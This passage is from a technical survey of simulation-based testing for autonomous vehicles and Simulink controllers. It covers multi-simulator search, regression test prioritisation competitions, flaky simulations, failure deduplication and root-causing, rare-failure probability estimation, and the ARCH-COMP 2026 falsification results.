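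The classifier explains only part of this lead. In another experiment, the researchers chose the simulator for each scenario at random. SimFusion found 17% more failures than random choice for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. On the highway, that works out to about 36 failures per run for random choice, more than twice the 16 found with the expensive simulator alone. Most of the gain there seems to come from mixing two simulators. Speed can't be the only reason, because in the cutting-in tests SimFusion considered slightly fewer scenarios than the expensive-only search and still found more failures.

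Collecting the classifier's training data for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours, and all six runs used the same classifier. Spread over these runs, training raises SimFusion's average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the surrogate including its own training. For a single pedestrian campaign, SimFusion would take about 152 seconds per confirmed failure, slightly more than the 142 seconds for the slower simulator alone. SimFusion therefore starts to save time with the second campaign, as long as the classifier remains accurate.

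SimFusion also misses failures. Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator, this time in the slow one, and 20% of the pedestrian tests and 16% of the FrenetiX tests failed. In the search that used only the slow simulator, 21% of all pedestrian tests had failed, so the pedestrian tests SimFusion skipped were hardly safer than those. An engineer can use SimFusion to find failures quickly, but shouldn't treat a pass in the fast simulator as evidence of safety. Even the slow simulator only approximates the physical world.

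Testers can also use a single recorded run to decide where to test next. A driving system may behave slightly differently each time, so a near miss in one run could be a collision in the next. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents Foresee, which searches the recording for moments when a vehicle or pedestrian came close to the car. It generates slightly different paths for the car and checks whether any of them would have come dangerously close to that vehicle or pedestrian. It then ranks the risky moments so that testers can focus their simulations on them.

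### Rerunning tests after a software change

After a few campaigns, an engineer has many tests. *Regression testing* means rerunning them after each software change to check that it has not broken anything. With 1,000 tests of 30 seconds each, this takes over eight hours.

For ordinary programs, engineers can often tell from the code which tests a change could affect. Jiang, Sun and Zheng (2025), in *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems*, explain why this is harder for robots and vehicles that use ROS, a common software framework. A small change in one module can affect perception, planning and control together. They describe three ways to save time:

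- *Selection* runs only the tests that matter for the change.
- *Prioritisation* runs the tests most likely to fail first.
- *Minimisation* removes redundant tests from the collection.

Of the 122 studies reviewed, 65 dealt with test prioritisation, 43 with selection and 29 with minimisation; some covered more than one. Most of the studies (88) concerned traditional software.

Competitions give a more direct comparison for self-driving cars. The first, described in *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025), compared five tools for selecting roads on which a car would fail. The organisers used 32,580 roads in 36 collections from AmbieGen, Frenetic and a variant of Frenetic. A simulated car had already driven on all of them, so the organisers could score the tools without new simulations. The tools could learn from 80% of each collection and then selected tests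 from the rest. The table gives averages over the 36 collections.

| Tool | Tests selected | Share that failed | Simulation time per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 80% | 65 s |
| DRVN | 14 | 74% | 73 s |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 54% | 116 s |
| CertiFail | 48 | 52% | 129 s |
| DETOUR | 68 | 47% | 124 s |
| Random selection | 88 | 38% | 156 s |

All five tools did better than random selection, but these metrics don't count the failing tests that a tool leaves out. The tools chose from about 181 tests per collection, of which roughly 69 would fail if the random selection was typical. ITS4SDC found about 55 of these and DRVN only about 10, although their scores are similar.

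The 2026 competition switched to prioritisation. Aryan, Starace and colleagues (2026), in *ICST Tool Competition 2026*, drew random sets of 10 to 200 tests from the same data and asked four tools to put the failing tests first. The main metric was the average percentage of faults detected (APFD):

APFD = 1 − (sum of the failing tests' positions) / (number of tests × number of failing tests) + 1 / (2 × number of tests)

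Suppose two out of ten tests fail. If the failing tests run first and third, the score is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. If they run fifth and ninth, it is 1 − 14/20 + 1/20 = 0.35. A random order scores 0.5 on average.

The table also includes ITEP4SDC, the only entrant in a sister competition that Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues (2026) ran on the same data (*SBFT Tool Competition 2026*).

| Tool | Average APFD | Simulation time to first failure | Sets it could order |
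|---|---|---|---|
| RoadFury | 0.80 | 52 s | 100% |
| ITEP4SDC | 0.79 | 55 s | 14.3% |
| EagleSemble | 0.78 | 46 s | 14.5% |
| RTE4SDC | 0.77 | 48 s | 100% |
| KSERESNET | 0.62 | 78 s | 100% |
| Random order | 0.50 | 146 s | 100% |

ITEP4SDC and EagleSemble could order only about one in seven sets, and their scores cover only those, so neither tool is reliable enough to use yet. RoadFury ordered every set, in under half a second on average. It also scored well above random order (0.83 against 0.52) on a second version of the metric, which takes each test's simulation time into account.

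RoadFury's score of 0.80 may be close to the maximum. Only one failing test can be first, so the best possible score is 1 minus half the share of tests that fail. If 38% of the tests failed, as in the random selections of 2025, the maximum was 0.81.

However, both competitions used stored results, so no tool had to deal with the main difficulty in regression testing, which is predicting how a change to the driving software would affect a test.

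### Which roads make informative tests

These tools can predict a result from the road alone because cars fail on some shapes of road much more often than on others. To find out which, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, took 6,122 tests from the same data, half of them failures. They calculated 19 features of each road, such as its length and its sharpest angle, and 181 features of the drive, such as how much the steering varied. They kept the ten features that best separated failures from passes, five of the road and five of the drive.

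The roads that best exposed failures had a long straight followed by a sharp bend. The car sped up on the straight and then had to steer abruptly. Roads that were mostly straight, or had one continuous curve, were much easier. The car failed more often on shorter roads, whereas Roseboom's long real-world roads had led to more failures than short random ones, so length alone is a poor guide. The data contained no intersections, traffic or bad weather, so the results may not carry over to tests that include them.

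Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a test would fail. They measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lower when a model raises false alarms or misses failures. The best model scored 0.889 with the road features alone and 0.936 with the driving features added. But the driving features exist only after the car has driven the road, so only the 0.889 applies to a test that hasn't been run yet.

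Using road features alone, the model flagged 87% of all failures, and 91% of the tests it flagged did fail. These figures depend on the even mix of passes and failures. In a collection where one test in ten fails, the same model would produce nearly as many false alarms as correct warnings.

The researchers add that such models need retraining when the driving software or the simulator changes. This limits their use in regression testing, because collecting new training data means running more simulations, which the model is supposed to avoid. An engineer can still use the old model to decide which tests to run first, but should also run a random sample of the tests it ranks last, because a software change may have caused failures on roads that used to be easy.

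## Confirming failures and judging what a campaign shows

A search ends with a list of runs that the oracle marked as failures. Some may be simulator artifacts, and many may be near-duplicates. Before developers start on a fix, a tester should rerun each failing scenario, try it in a second simulator, group the duplicates, look for the cause and, where it is safe, reproduce the failure on a physical vehicle.

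### Running the same scenario again

A *flaky simulation* gives different results across runs of the same scenario. Physics engines round numbers, parallel programs finish in a different order each time, and messages between the simulator and the driving software arrive late. These small differences add up in a closed loop.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how often this changes the verdict. They generated 1,000 random scenarios for each of four setups and 100 for a fifth, TransFuser, which is slow to run. They ran every scenario ten times. The table shows the share of scenarios that passed in some runs and failed in others.

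| Simulator and driving system | Time per run | Keeping to the lane | Keeping clear of other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1.5 min | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 5.6 min | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| CARLA, TransFuser | 12 min | 40% | 4% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, with traffic | 2 min | 66.9% | 74.4% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty road | 1 min | 0.9% | – |

The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, so the traffic, weather and other additions to the scenario probably account for much of the difference. Other tests on empty roads were similarly stable, with 1% to 5% flaky in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022). *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) also studies this problem.

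Some of the figures from Amini and colleagues are inconsistent. In BeamNG with traffic, 744 scenarios came too close to another vehicle in at least one of ten runs, and 744 changed verdict between runs, so none can have failed more than nine times. Running each scenario once should then give at most about 670 failures, but the study reports 712. With CARLA's autopilot, 645 scenarios failed the same distance requirement at least once and only 66 changed verdict. The other 579 must have failed every time, yet the study reports no failures when each scenario was run once.

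Of Pylot's 1,000 scenarios, 66 failed this requirement at least once, and 64 of those also passed at least once. Running each scenario once revealed only 19 failures. A scenario that could fail therefore did so in about 29% of runs on average, and a tester who reran a failure once would usually see it pass.

Running each scenario once and repeating only those that failed or came close takes fewer simulations than running every scenario ten times. Amini and colleagues used 10,000 simulations to run 1,000 scenarios ten times each, which revealed 66 failures in Pylot. At Pylot's single-run failure rate, running 10,000 different scenarios once each would reveal about 190. Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers that predict from a single run whether a scenario's score will vary, with F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.96 in three setups. A tester could use such a classifier to decide what to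 rerun.

The run in which the search found the failure should not count towards the scenario's failure rate, because the search selected the scenario for having failed. If a tester runs the scenario ten more times and it fails three times, the best estimate of its failure rate is 30%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65%.

Flakiness also makes it harder to confirm a fix. A scenario that fails 30% of the time passes a single run 70% of the time even if the developers changed nothing. It would pass nine runs in a row only 4% of the time, so nine consecutive passes is a reasonable minimum.

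Some testers discard flaky tests, as in the 2022 road study. Amini and colleagues watched the reruns of 40 flaky tests to see what varied. In one, the streets disappeared and the car left the ground, which is plainly a simulator fault. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by suddenly spinning. The other 28 showed ordinary driving with small differences, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and narrowly missed it in others. Discarding all 40 would have hidden real weaknesses in the driving systems, because a car that crashes in only some runs still has a fault.

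### Trying a second simulator

Repeating a test can't reveal an error that a simulator makes every time, such as giving tyres too little grip. A second simulator, built on different technology, may not share the error. Birchler and colleagues for this reason recommend running tests in several simulated environments.

*Digital siblings* are two general-purpose simulators that test the same driving system together. *Two is Better Than One* introduced the idea with BeamNG, which models a car as masses joined by springs, and Udacity, which treats it as a rigid body. The researchers tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane, in four steps:

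1. Search for dangerous roads separately in each simulator, using DeepHyperion's map of road types.
2. Run the roads from each simulator in the other one.
3. For each square of the map, work out the share of roads on which the car failed in each simulator.
4. Multiply the two shares.

Each square's score is the car's failure rate in one simulator multiplied by its failure rate in the other. If the car fails on 80% of the roads in a square in one simulator and 50% in the other, the square scores 0.4. If it never fails in one of them, the square scores zero. The score gives a cautious ranking but isn't a true probability. If the car fails on the same half of the roads in both simulators, the square scores only 0.25, even though the simulators agree on every road.

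The researchers compared these scores with failures in a *digital twin*, a simulator built to copy a particular vehicle, here a small electric car. Together, the two siblings predicted the twin's failures better than either did alone.

The method's weakness is that each search uses only one simulator, so it can use its whole budget refining failures that the other simulator does not reproduce. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) compare simulators during the search. Their tool, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators and favours roads whose scores are similar and indicate danger in both.

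The MultiSim study tested three lane-keeping systems with pairs of simulators drawn from BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, which simulates a small car. It counted a failure as valid if it did not depend on the simulator. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator. MultiSim's share was only slightly higher than that of digital siblings, but it also found up to 3.4 times as many valid failures. With BeamNG and Udacity, however, digital siblings found their first valid failure sooner.

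More than half of the failures from a single simulator therefore did not recur in other simulators. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the car left its lane in Donkey and BeamNG but stayed in it in Udacity. That disagreement alone doesn't show which simulator is right. If only one of them models a wet road properly, a tester who requires agreement will discard the real failure. Two simulators can also share a mistake, so passing in both doesn't prove that the car is safe. A tester can use agreement to decide which failures to investigate first, but should keep the rest.

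### Grouping duplicates

Testers can group the remaining failures by their inputs or by what the system did, and the two methods can produce different groupings. Suppose a search with the braking car returns four collisions, all with a pedestrian who walks at 1 metre per second.

| Collision | Car speed (km/h) | Starting distance (m) | Light | When the car braked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | Day | 2.0 s after the pedestrian set off |
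| B | 52 | 41 | Day | 2.0 s after the pedestrian set off |
| C | 51 | 40 | Dusk | Never |
| D | 30 | 22 | Dusk | Never |

Grouping by speed and distance puts A, B and C together and leaves D on its own. Grouping by braking pairs A with B and C with D. The second grouping is more useful to developers because it points to two possible faults: a slow reaction in daylight and a missed detection at dusk.

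The oracle's labels are too coarse for this job. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran a test generator called DriveFuzz 1,000 times on Autoware, and 169 runs failed. Of these, 150 included a red-light violation, 76 a lane departure, 23 a collision and 10 a car that got stuck, with many runs in several categories. A developer learns little from a group of 150 red-light violations. Some labels were also wrong. A manual check disagreed with the recorded labels in 13 cases and left 19 uncertain.

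With any method of grouping failures, someone has to decide how different two failures must be to count separately. A stricter or looser limit changes the total, so a campaign's report should state the limit along with the number of groups. Organizers of competitions for drone-testing tools have faced the same choice when scoring the diversity of tests.

### Finding the cause

A failing scenario usually contains elements that have nothing to do with the failure. *Delta debugging*, which Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced for ordinary software, removes them automatically. The algorithm splits the test into parts, runs smaller versions, and repeats the process on a version that still fails. It stops when removing any single element makes the failure disappear.

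Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian in a scenario that also has rain, a parked van and an oncoming car. The algorithm first removes the van and the oncoming car. The self-driving car still hits the pedestrian, so neither vehicle is needed for the failure. If the rain is also removed, the car stops in time, and without the pedestrian there is nobody to hit, so the failure needs both the pedestrian and the rain.

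This procedure is unreliable when simulations are flaky. If the collision occurs in only 30% of runs, the first shortened scenario has a 70% chance of passing, which would lead the algorithm to conclude wrongly that the van or the oncoming car was necessary. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) solves this by running each shortened test several times and checking statistically whether it produces the same kind of failure. Repeating every candidate takes too long, so a faster version tentatively accepts reductions and repeats runs only when it needs to confirm one. Another version also tries to start the shortened test at a moment when the surroundings are stable.

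A method for shortening failing tests was tried on a small wheeled robot in simulation and on software that assigns lifts to passengers. A lift test can cover a full day and thousands of passengers. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the removed parts had added random variation. Shortening a test before rerunning it many times may therefore reduce the number of simulations needed as well as save developers' time.

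A short failing test is still only one example, and developers can fix that example without fixing the fault. *Bug2Scenario*, from November 2026, turns one failure into a family of tests with the same cause. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the scenario, the oracle's result and the recorded run, and describes the cause. For example, another vehicle partly blocks the route and the car fails to slow down.
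2. The model proposes variations, such as different weather or a different position for the other vehicle, that should keep this cause.
3. A program with fixed rules turns each proposal into exact coordinates and rejects impossible ones.
4. The simulator runs the new scenario, and a person checks whether the car failed for the same reason.

The last step is necessary because failures with the same label can have different causes, and a variation may produce a new failure. In one case the original failure was a collision, but a language model given only the failure's label produced a scenario in which the car ran a red light.

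Cao and colleagues chose 30 of the 169 failures and had each of six language models write two variations of every one. They compared the 180 first variations with 180 that the same models wrote from only a summary of the scenario and the failure's label.

| Manual verdict | *Bug2Scenario* | Summary and label only |
|---|---|---|
| Same cause | 65 | 53 |
| Cause partly kept, or evidence incomplete | 34 | 27 |
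| Different cause or no failure | 81 | 100 |

The difference in the first row could easily be chance (p = 0.104). Adding the second row gives 99 against 80, which is statistically significant (p = 0.011), but not all of those 99 variations are failures, because only 94 variations triggered any oracle by the study's counts. The test also treats the 180 pairs as independent, although six come from each original failure, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-values suggest.

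The method worked best on simple failures, keeping the cause in 62.5% of variations when the original had one label but in 5.6% when it had three. For originals that included a collision, the figure was 11%, slightly below the simpler method's 15%. Cao and colleagues then gave one model four more rounds, with feedback, on nine failures that had produced no successful variation. It succeeded on three, all in the first two rounds, and made 132 further attempts in total.

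*Bug2Scenario* is useful for building a set of regression tests, provided a person checks them. It describes the cause of a failure in terms of the traffic scene, so developers still have to find the fault in the software.

### Reproducing the failure on a physical vehicle

Simulated motors lack some of the play and delay of real ones, and simulated cameras miss some reflections. Birchler and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between simulation and reality by driving the same test in both and comparing the paths. *SensoDat* (2024) notes that drones also behave differently in simulated tests than in the real world.

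The digital siblings study gives only indirect evidence about failures on a physical vehicle. The researchers compared failures in the siblings with failures in a digital twin of Donkey Car, a radio-controlled car at one-sixteenth of full size, but did not drive the generated roads with the physical car. They justify using the twin with an earlier experiment, in which three lane-keeping networks produced statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles in the twin and on the physical car. However, two cars can have the same distribution of steering angles and still leave the road in different places.

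A full-size twin is also expensive, and building one can take up to five years. The siblings study tried a cheaper way to narrow the gap between simulated and real camera images. It trained a network to make simulated images look like photographs from the physical car's test track, using 5,000 images from each simulator and 5,000 real ones. This changes how the road looks but not the physics of the car. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) has since studied the reality gap itself.

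Engineers can run only a few physical tests, so they have to choose them well. Parashar and Fan describe methods that combine simulated and physical tests in one campaign and consider the cost of each when choosing the next test. The physical tests should include some scenarios that passed in simulation. If engineers rerun only the scenarios that failed in simulation, they learn how many of those failures were false alarms but not how many real failures the simulator missed. For a pedestrian test, they would use a soft dummy and begin at low speed, but some scenarios will still be too dangerous to try.

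### Why a failure count is not a failure rate

Suppose a campaign ends with 16 confirmed collisions in 100 tests. This doesn't mean that the car will hit 16% of pedestrians. A failure rate depends on how often each scenario occurs in use, which engineers call the *operating distribution*. The failure probability is

failure probability = sum over all scenarios of (share of the scenario in use × chance that the system fails in it)

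The invented figures below divide pedestrian crossings into three kinds.

| Where the pedestrian sets off | Share of real crossings | Chance of a collision | Tests in a guided search | Expected collisions in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 45 m ahead | 99% | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| 30 to 45 m ahead | 0.9% | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Less than 30 m ahead | 0.1% | 20% | 80 | 16 |

The failure probability is 0.009 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.00029, or about one collision in 3,450 crossings. The search's 16% is more than 500 times as high, and a better search algorithm would raise it further without making the car less safe.

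A tester can estimate the failure probability directly by drawing scenarios at random from the operating distribution. Drawing evenly from each parameter's range, as most random baselines do, doesn't give this estimate, because some values occur more often than others in operation. For example, pedestrians step out at 10 metres less often than at 60.

Such a test may well end without any failures. In that case, the *rule of three* puts the failure probability below about 3/n with 95% confidence, where n is the number of independent runs. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so with a higher failure probability, all n runs would rarely pass.

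A three-hour campaign of 30-second runs gives 360 runs and a limit of 0.83%, almost 30 times the true value in the example. To show that fewer than one crossing in 100,000 ends in a collision, the tester would need 300,000 runs without a failure, which would take 104 days on one simulator. The runs must be separate draws from the operating distribution, so ten repetitions of one scenario don't count as ten runs. If the software changes, the tester must start the count again.

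### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

In *importance sampling*, testers draw dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in use, then correct for this by weighting each run. The weight is the scenario's probability in use divided by its probability of being drawn in testing. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failing runs' weights divided by the total number of runs.

In the example, a tester could draw 10% of 1,000 runs from the far crossings, 40% from the middle ones and 50% from the near ones.

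| Where the pedestrian sets off | Runs | Weight | Expected collisions | Sum of their weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 45 m ahead | 100 | 0.99 / 0.1 = 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 to 45 m ahead | 400 | 0.009 / 0.4 = 0.0225 | 4 | 0.09 |
| Less than 30 m ahead | 500 | 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 | 100 | 0.20 |

The weights add up to 0.29, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct 0.00029. If the tester had instead drawn 1,000 runs from ordinary traffic, the chance of seeing no collision would have been 75%.

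Where the weights are large, one failure can change the estimate greatly. One collision among the far crossings would add 9.9 to the sum and raise the estimate 35-fold. Testers can limit this effect by drawing half of all runs from the operating distribution, which caps every weight at 2.

*Subset simulation* estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. If 10% of crossings bring the car within 2 metres of the pedestrian, 10% of those bring it within 1 metre, and 3% of those end in a collision, the failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.03%. Each stage is common enough to estimate with a modest number of runs. The method saves more runs when the failure is rarer. For example, six stages of 10% each describe a failure that happens once in a million crossings.

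To get enough runs for a stage, the algorithm makes small changes to scenarios that reached it, much as an evolutionary algorithm mutates its survivors. But it accepts changes according to a rule that keeps the sample in line with the operating distribution. In the simplest version, if a changed crossing is one tenth as common in traffic as the original, the algorithm accepts it only one time in ten, and otherwise counts the original again. It also rejects any changed scenario that no longer reaches the stage.

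An evolutionary search has no such rule. It keeps scenarios for their fitness, however uncommon they are, and each new test depends on the results of earlier ones. Nobody knows the probability that the search would produce a particular crossing, so nobody can calculate that crossing's weight. The rule of three fails for the same reason. A guided search that finds nothing in 360 runs isn't necessarily stronger evidence than 360 random runs, because 300 of its runs may have been near-copies of one harmless crossing.

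The results of an evolutionary search can still help with the estimate. A tester can use them to find the dangerous regions, choose fixed probabilities that favour these regions, and draw new scenarios with those probabilities. The estimate uses only the new runs, whose weights are known.

Every such estimate also depends on the operating distribution, which engineers must infer from traffic data. In the example, if near crossings made up 0.2% of the total instead of 0.1%, the failure probability would rise from 0.029% to 0.049%. Data on such rare crossings are usually poor. The estimate also describes the simulated car, so it includes any errors the simulator makes.

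### What practitioners think of the research

Carmakers need to know when they have tested enough, and research on finding failures doesn't answer that. Song and colleagues documented this mismatch in a May 2026 study with 21 practitioners at one car company. Four practitioners first proposed 12 open questions about testing automated cars. Half concerned completeness, such as which coverage measure to use and how much testing is enough.

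Five practitioners then rated the questions from 1 to 5. Two questions shared the highest average, 4.4. One was how the move to end-to-end driving systems should change testing, and the other was how to argue that the testing of such a system is complete. The credibility of simulators and the simulation-to-reality gap came next, at 4.2.

Song and colleagues searched for research on the top two questions and selected 17 studies from 1,389. Sixteen generate critical scenarios, and only one addresses completeness. This was a quick review for one company, so the ratio may not represent the whole field, but most work on search-based testing also emphasizes finding failures.

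In a workshop, the researchers summarised each study for the practitioners and recorded their reactions. Besides the opinions on MORLOT and on tests near a car's physical limits, the reactions included the following.

| What the method does | The practitioners' verdict |
|---|---|
| Fixes the less important parameters and searches the others | Highly useful for a growing collection of scenarios |
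| Compares two versions of a driving system (CoCoMagic) | Could support regression testing |
| Mutates scenarios under the simulator's rules | Promising, but many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers can't freely change |
| Prints a misleading pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt | Highly relevant, because clothing colours had already caused missed detections |
| Changes individual pixels in the camera images | Doubtful, because a real camera might never record such images |
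| Generates videos of dangerous traffic from several cameras | Promising, but too complex to add to the company's tools without much work |
| Looks for automated cars that block one another | Less important than collisions for now |

The practitioners generally preferred methods that draw on real traffic data or otherwise keep scenarios plausible. They based these opinions on summaries, since nobody at the workshop had tried the tools on the company's own software.

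One of the 16 studies estimates a failure probability by learning a distribution of scenarios from recordings of car-following and applying subset simulation. The practitioners said the company already used similar techniques, but that they struggled with scenarios described by many parameters.

The only study on completeness uses a method that starts from a list of driving skills, such as changing lanes. The method finds examples of each skill in recorded driving, learns which speeds and distances occur together, and generates plausible variations. The practitioners considered the study highly relevant because it resembled their own work, but they could not learn from it what coverage to aim for, how much they could realistically achieve, or how a coverage figure would relate to safety.

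## Controllers tested against timed requirements

Engineers often simulate a controller, such as the one that shifts a car's gears, before installing it in a vehicle. Many build the model in Simulink, where they draw the controller and the machine it controls as connected blocks. The model's inputs are signals over time, such as throttle and brake pedal positions during a 50-second drive. Engineers can write the requirement in temporal logic and use robustness, the signed margin by which a run satisfies it, as the fitness function. Falsification tools search for an input that makes this margin negative.

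Researchers have compared such tools every year since 2017 in the ARCH-COMP competition. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. Its models include an automatic gearbox, an engine's fuel controller, an F-16 that must not hit the ground, and a pacemaker that must deliver between 8 and 15 pulses in ten seconds. Most of the models are small; the gearbox has 69 blocks, and a simulation took 0.36 seconds on a laptop in the tests reported in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (Formica, Fan and Menghi, 2022).

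### Turning a signal into a list of numbers

An input signal has a value at every instant, so engineers reduce it to a short list of numbers that a search can vary. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method. For each input, the engineer chooses a range, a number of *control points* and an interpolation rule. The search sets the values at the control points, and the rule fills in the signal between them, for example with constant steps, straight lines or a smooth curve.

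*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) represents each gearbox test as a list of ten numbers, with seven control points for the throttle (0 to 100) and three for the brake (0 to 325), evenly spaced over 50 seconds.

An engineer who tries only one signal shape can easily miss failures. One gearbox rule requires first gear, once engaged, to stay engaged for 2.5 seconds. In one setting of the competition, teams choose the shape of the signals. The other setting prescribes constant steps, with a jump at most every five seconds. Random sampling broke the rule in one of ten attempts with free shapes, after 923 simulations, and in all ten with steps, after 21 simulations on average. The same rule for second gear was harder to break with steps, taking 74 simulations instead of 4.

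### Keeping the speed below 120

The competition's simplest gearbox requirement is that the car must stay below 120 mph for the first 20 seconds. Its robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that period. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give two inputs without braking, one that keeps the car below the limit and one that takes it above.

| Throttle at the seven control points | Highest speed in the first 20 s | Robustness |
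|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 119.6 | 0.4 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 120.2 | −0.2 |

The third control point is at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so in the first input the throttle is already closing when the 20 seconds end. This keeps the car just below the limit. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, which the requirement allows.

Even full throttle breaks the limit by only 0.2 mph, so the violations occupy a tiny part of the search space. Random sampling found none in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each, which by the rule of three puts the failing share of the space below 0.02%. Yet a person would probably try full throttle first, so it makes sense to test the extreme values of every input before starting a search.

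The violation also says more about the engine's power than about any fault in the gearbox software. These benchmarks mainly test the search tools.

### How the tools choose the next signal

*S-TaLiRo*, an open-source tool that several others build on, optimises robustness directly. It picks random control points, simulates the model and computes the robustness. If the result is positive, a standard search algorithm proposes new control points. The default is simulated annealing, which changes the current input slightly and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version, entered the competition with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of earlier results to choose the next test.

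*ARIsTEO*, the tool of Menghi and colleagues, is for models that take a long time to simulate. It learns a surrogate that predicts the model's output signals step by step, not just the final score. In the competition's version, each new output value is a weighted sum of two earlier outputs and two earlier inputs. The tool works as follows:

1. Simulate the original model once and fit the surrogate to the recorded signals.
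2. Search the surrogate for a violation.
3. Run the resulting input on the original model.
4. If the original passes, add this run to the training data, refit the surrogate and return to step 2.

One simulation is enough to start because every time step is a training example. A simulated day of an industrial satellite model took about 84 minutes to run and supplied almost 2.8 million examples. ARIsTEO found violations of all three of the satellite's requirements in about four hours each. S-TaLiRo found no violation of the two stricter requirements in the same time, but only two or three simulations fit in four hours, which is too few for much of a search.

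*ATheNA*, whose mix of automatic and engineer-written fitness functions came up earlier, combines them like this:

fitness = p × robustness + (1 − p) × engineer's score

For the speed limit, the engineer's score can be the average brake minus the average throttle, each scaled from 0 to 1. Full throttle without braking scores −1, and the near miss in the table scores about −0.4. Whether a run counts as a violation depends only on its robustness.

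With one set of input ranges, weighting the engineer's score and robustness equally raised the share of attempts that violated the speed limit from 18% to 78%. With another set, no weighting got above 2%. The best weight also varied between requirements. For the first-gear rule, the engineer's score alone succeeded in 36% of attempts and robustness alone in 4%. For a rule about speed and engine revolutions, the engineer's score alone succeeded in 40% and robustness alone in 100%. Two undergraduates took six minutes on average to write such a score, and for five of six requirements at least one of them wrote a score that led to a violation.

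However, an engineer's score can nearly specify the failing input. In 2026, for the first-gear rule, the ATheNA team studied the model and wrote a score that rewarded first three throttle values close to 35%, 0% and 50%. The search did not use robustness at all. With step signals, it still needed 86 simulations on average, four times as many as random sampling.

*CRLFal* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose the pedal positions step by step during the run. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already done this with a reward based on robustness, but such a reward can give poor guidance. For example, if the car reaches 115 mph after eight seconds and then slows down, the margin for the whole run stays at 5 until the car exceeds 115, so it doesn't show whether the later pedal positions were good choices.

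CRLFal instead bases the reward on how much the latest step contributes to a violation. One neural network chooses the inputs, and another estimates the reward they will lead to. *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications through Causation-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar feedback to train controllers that meet timed requirements.

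Of the other four entrants, FlexiFal trains a decision tree to predict robustness. FalCAuN learns a simplified model with a finite number of states and checks it for violations. ForeSee chooses which parts of a formula to score. GLLMPro prompts a language model, GPT-5, to generate new inputs from the requirement, the signal names and the earlier results.

### What the 2026 competition found

Each tool had ten attempts per requirement, normally with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The teams ran their own experiments and submitted the inputs they found. Khandait then checked that the inputs were within the allowed ranges and broke the requirement.

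The checks failed to confirm the violations FalCAuN reported for one rule, and some of its mismatches arise because it doesn't account for what happens between sampled moments. The checks also rejected some fuel-controller tests because a throttle angle just below the forbidden 61.2 degrees was exported as exactly 61.2. The checking program doesn't yet support the F-16 or the synthetic benchmarks.

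The table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten with step signals. The average number of simulations in those attempts is in brackets.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (22) | 10 (83) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) | 10 (14) |
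| First gear stays engaged for 2.5 s | 10 (21) | 10 (14) | 10 (86) | 10 (41) | 10 (34) | 10 (36) | 10 (10) |
| Speed below 50 for 8 s, if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| 8 to 15 pacemaker pulses in 10 s | 6 (576) | 7 (784) | 10 (130) | not entered | 0 | 10 (5) | 10 (201) |

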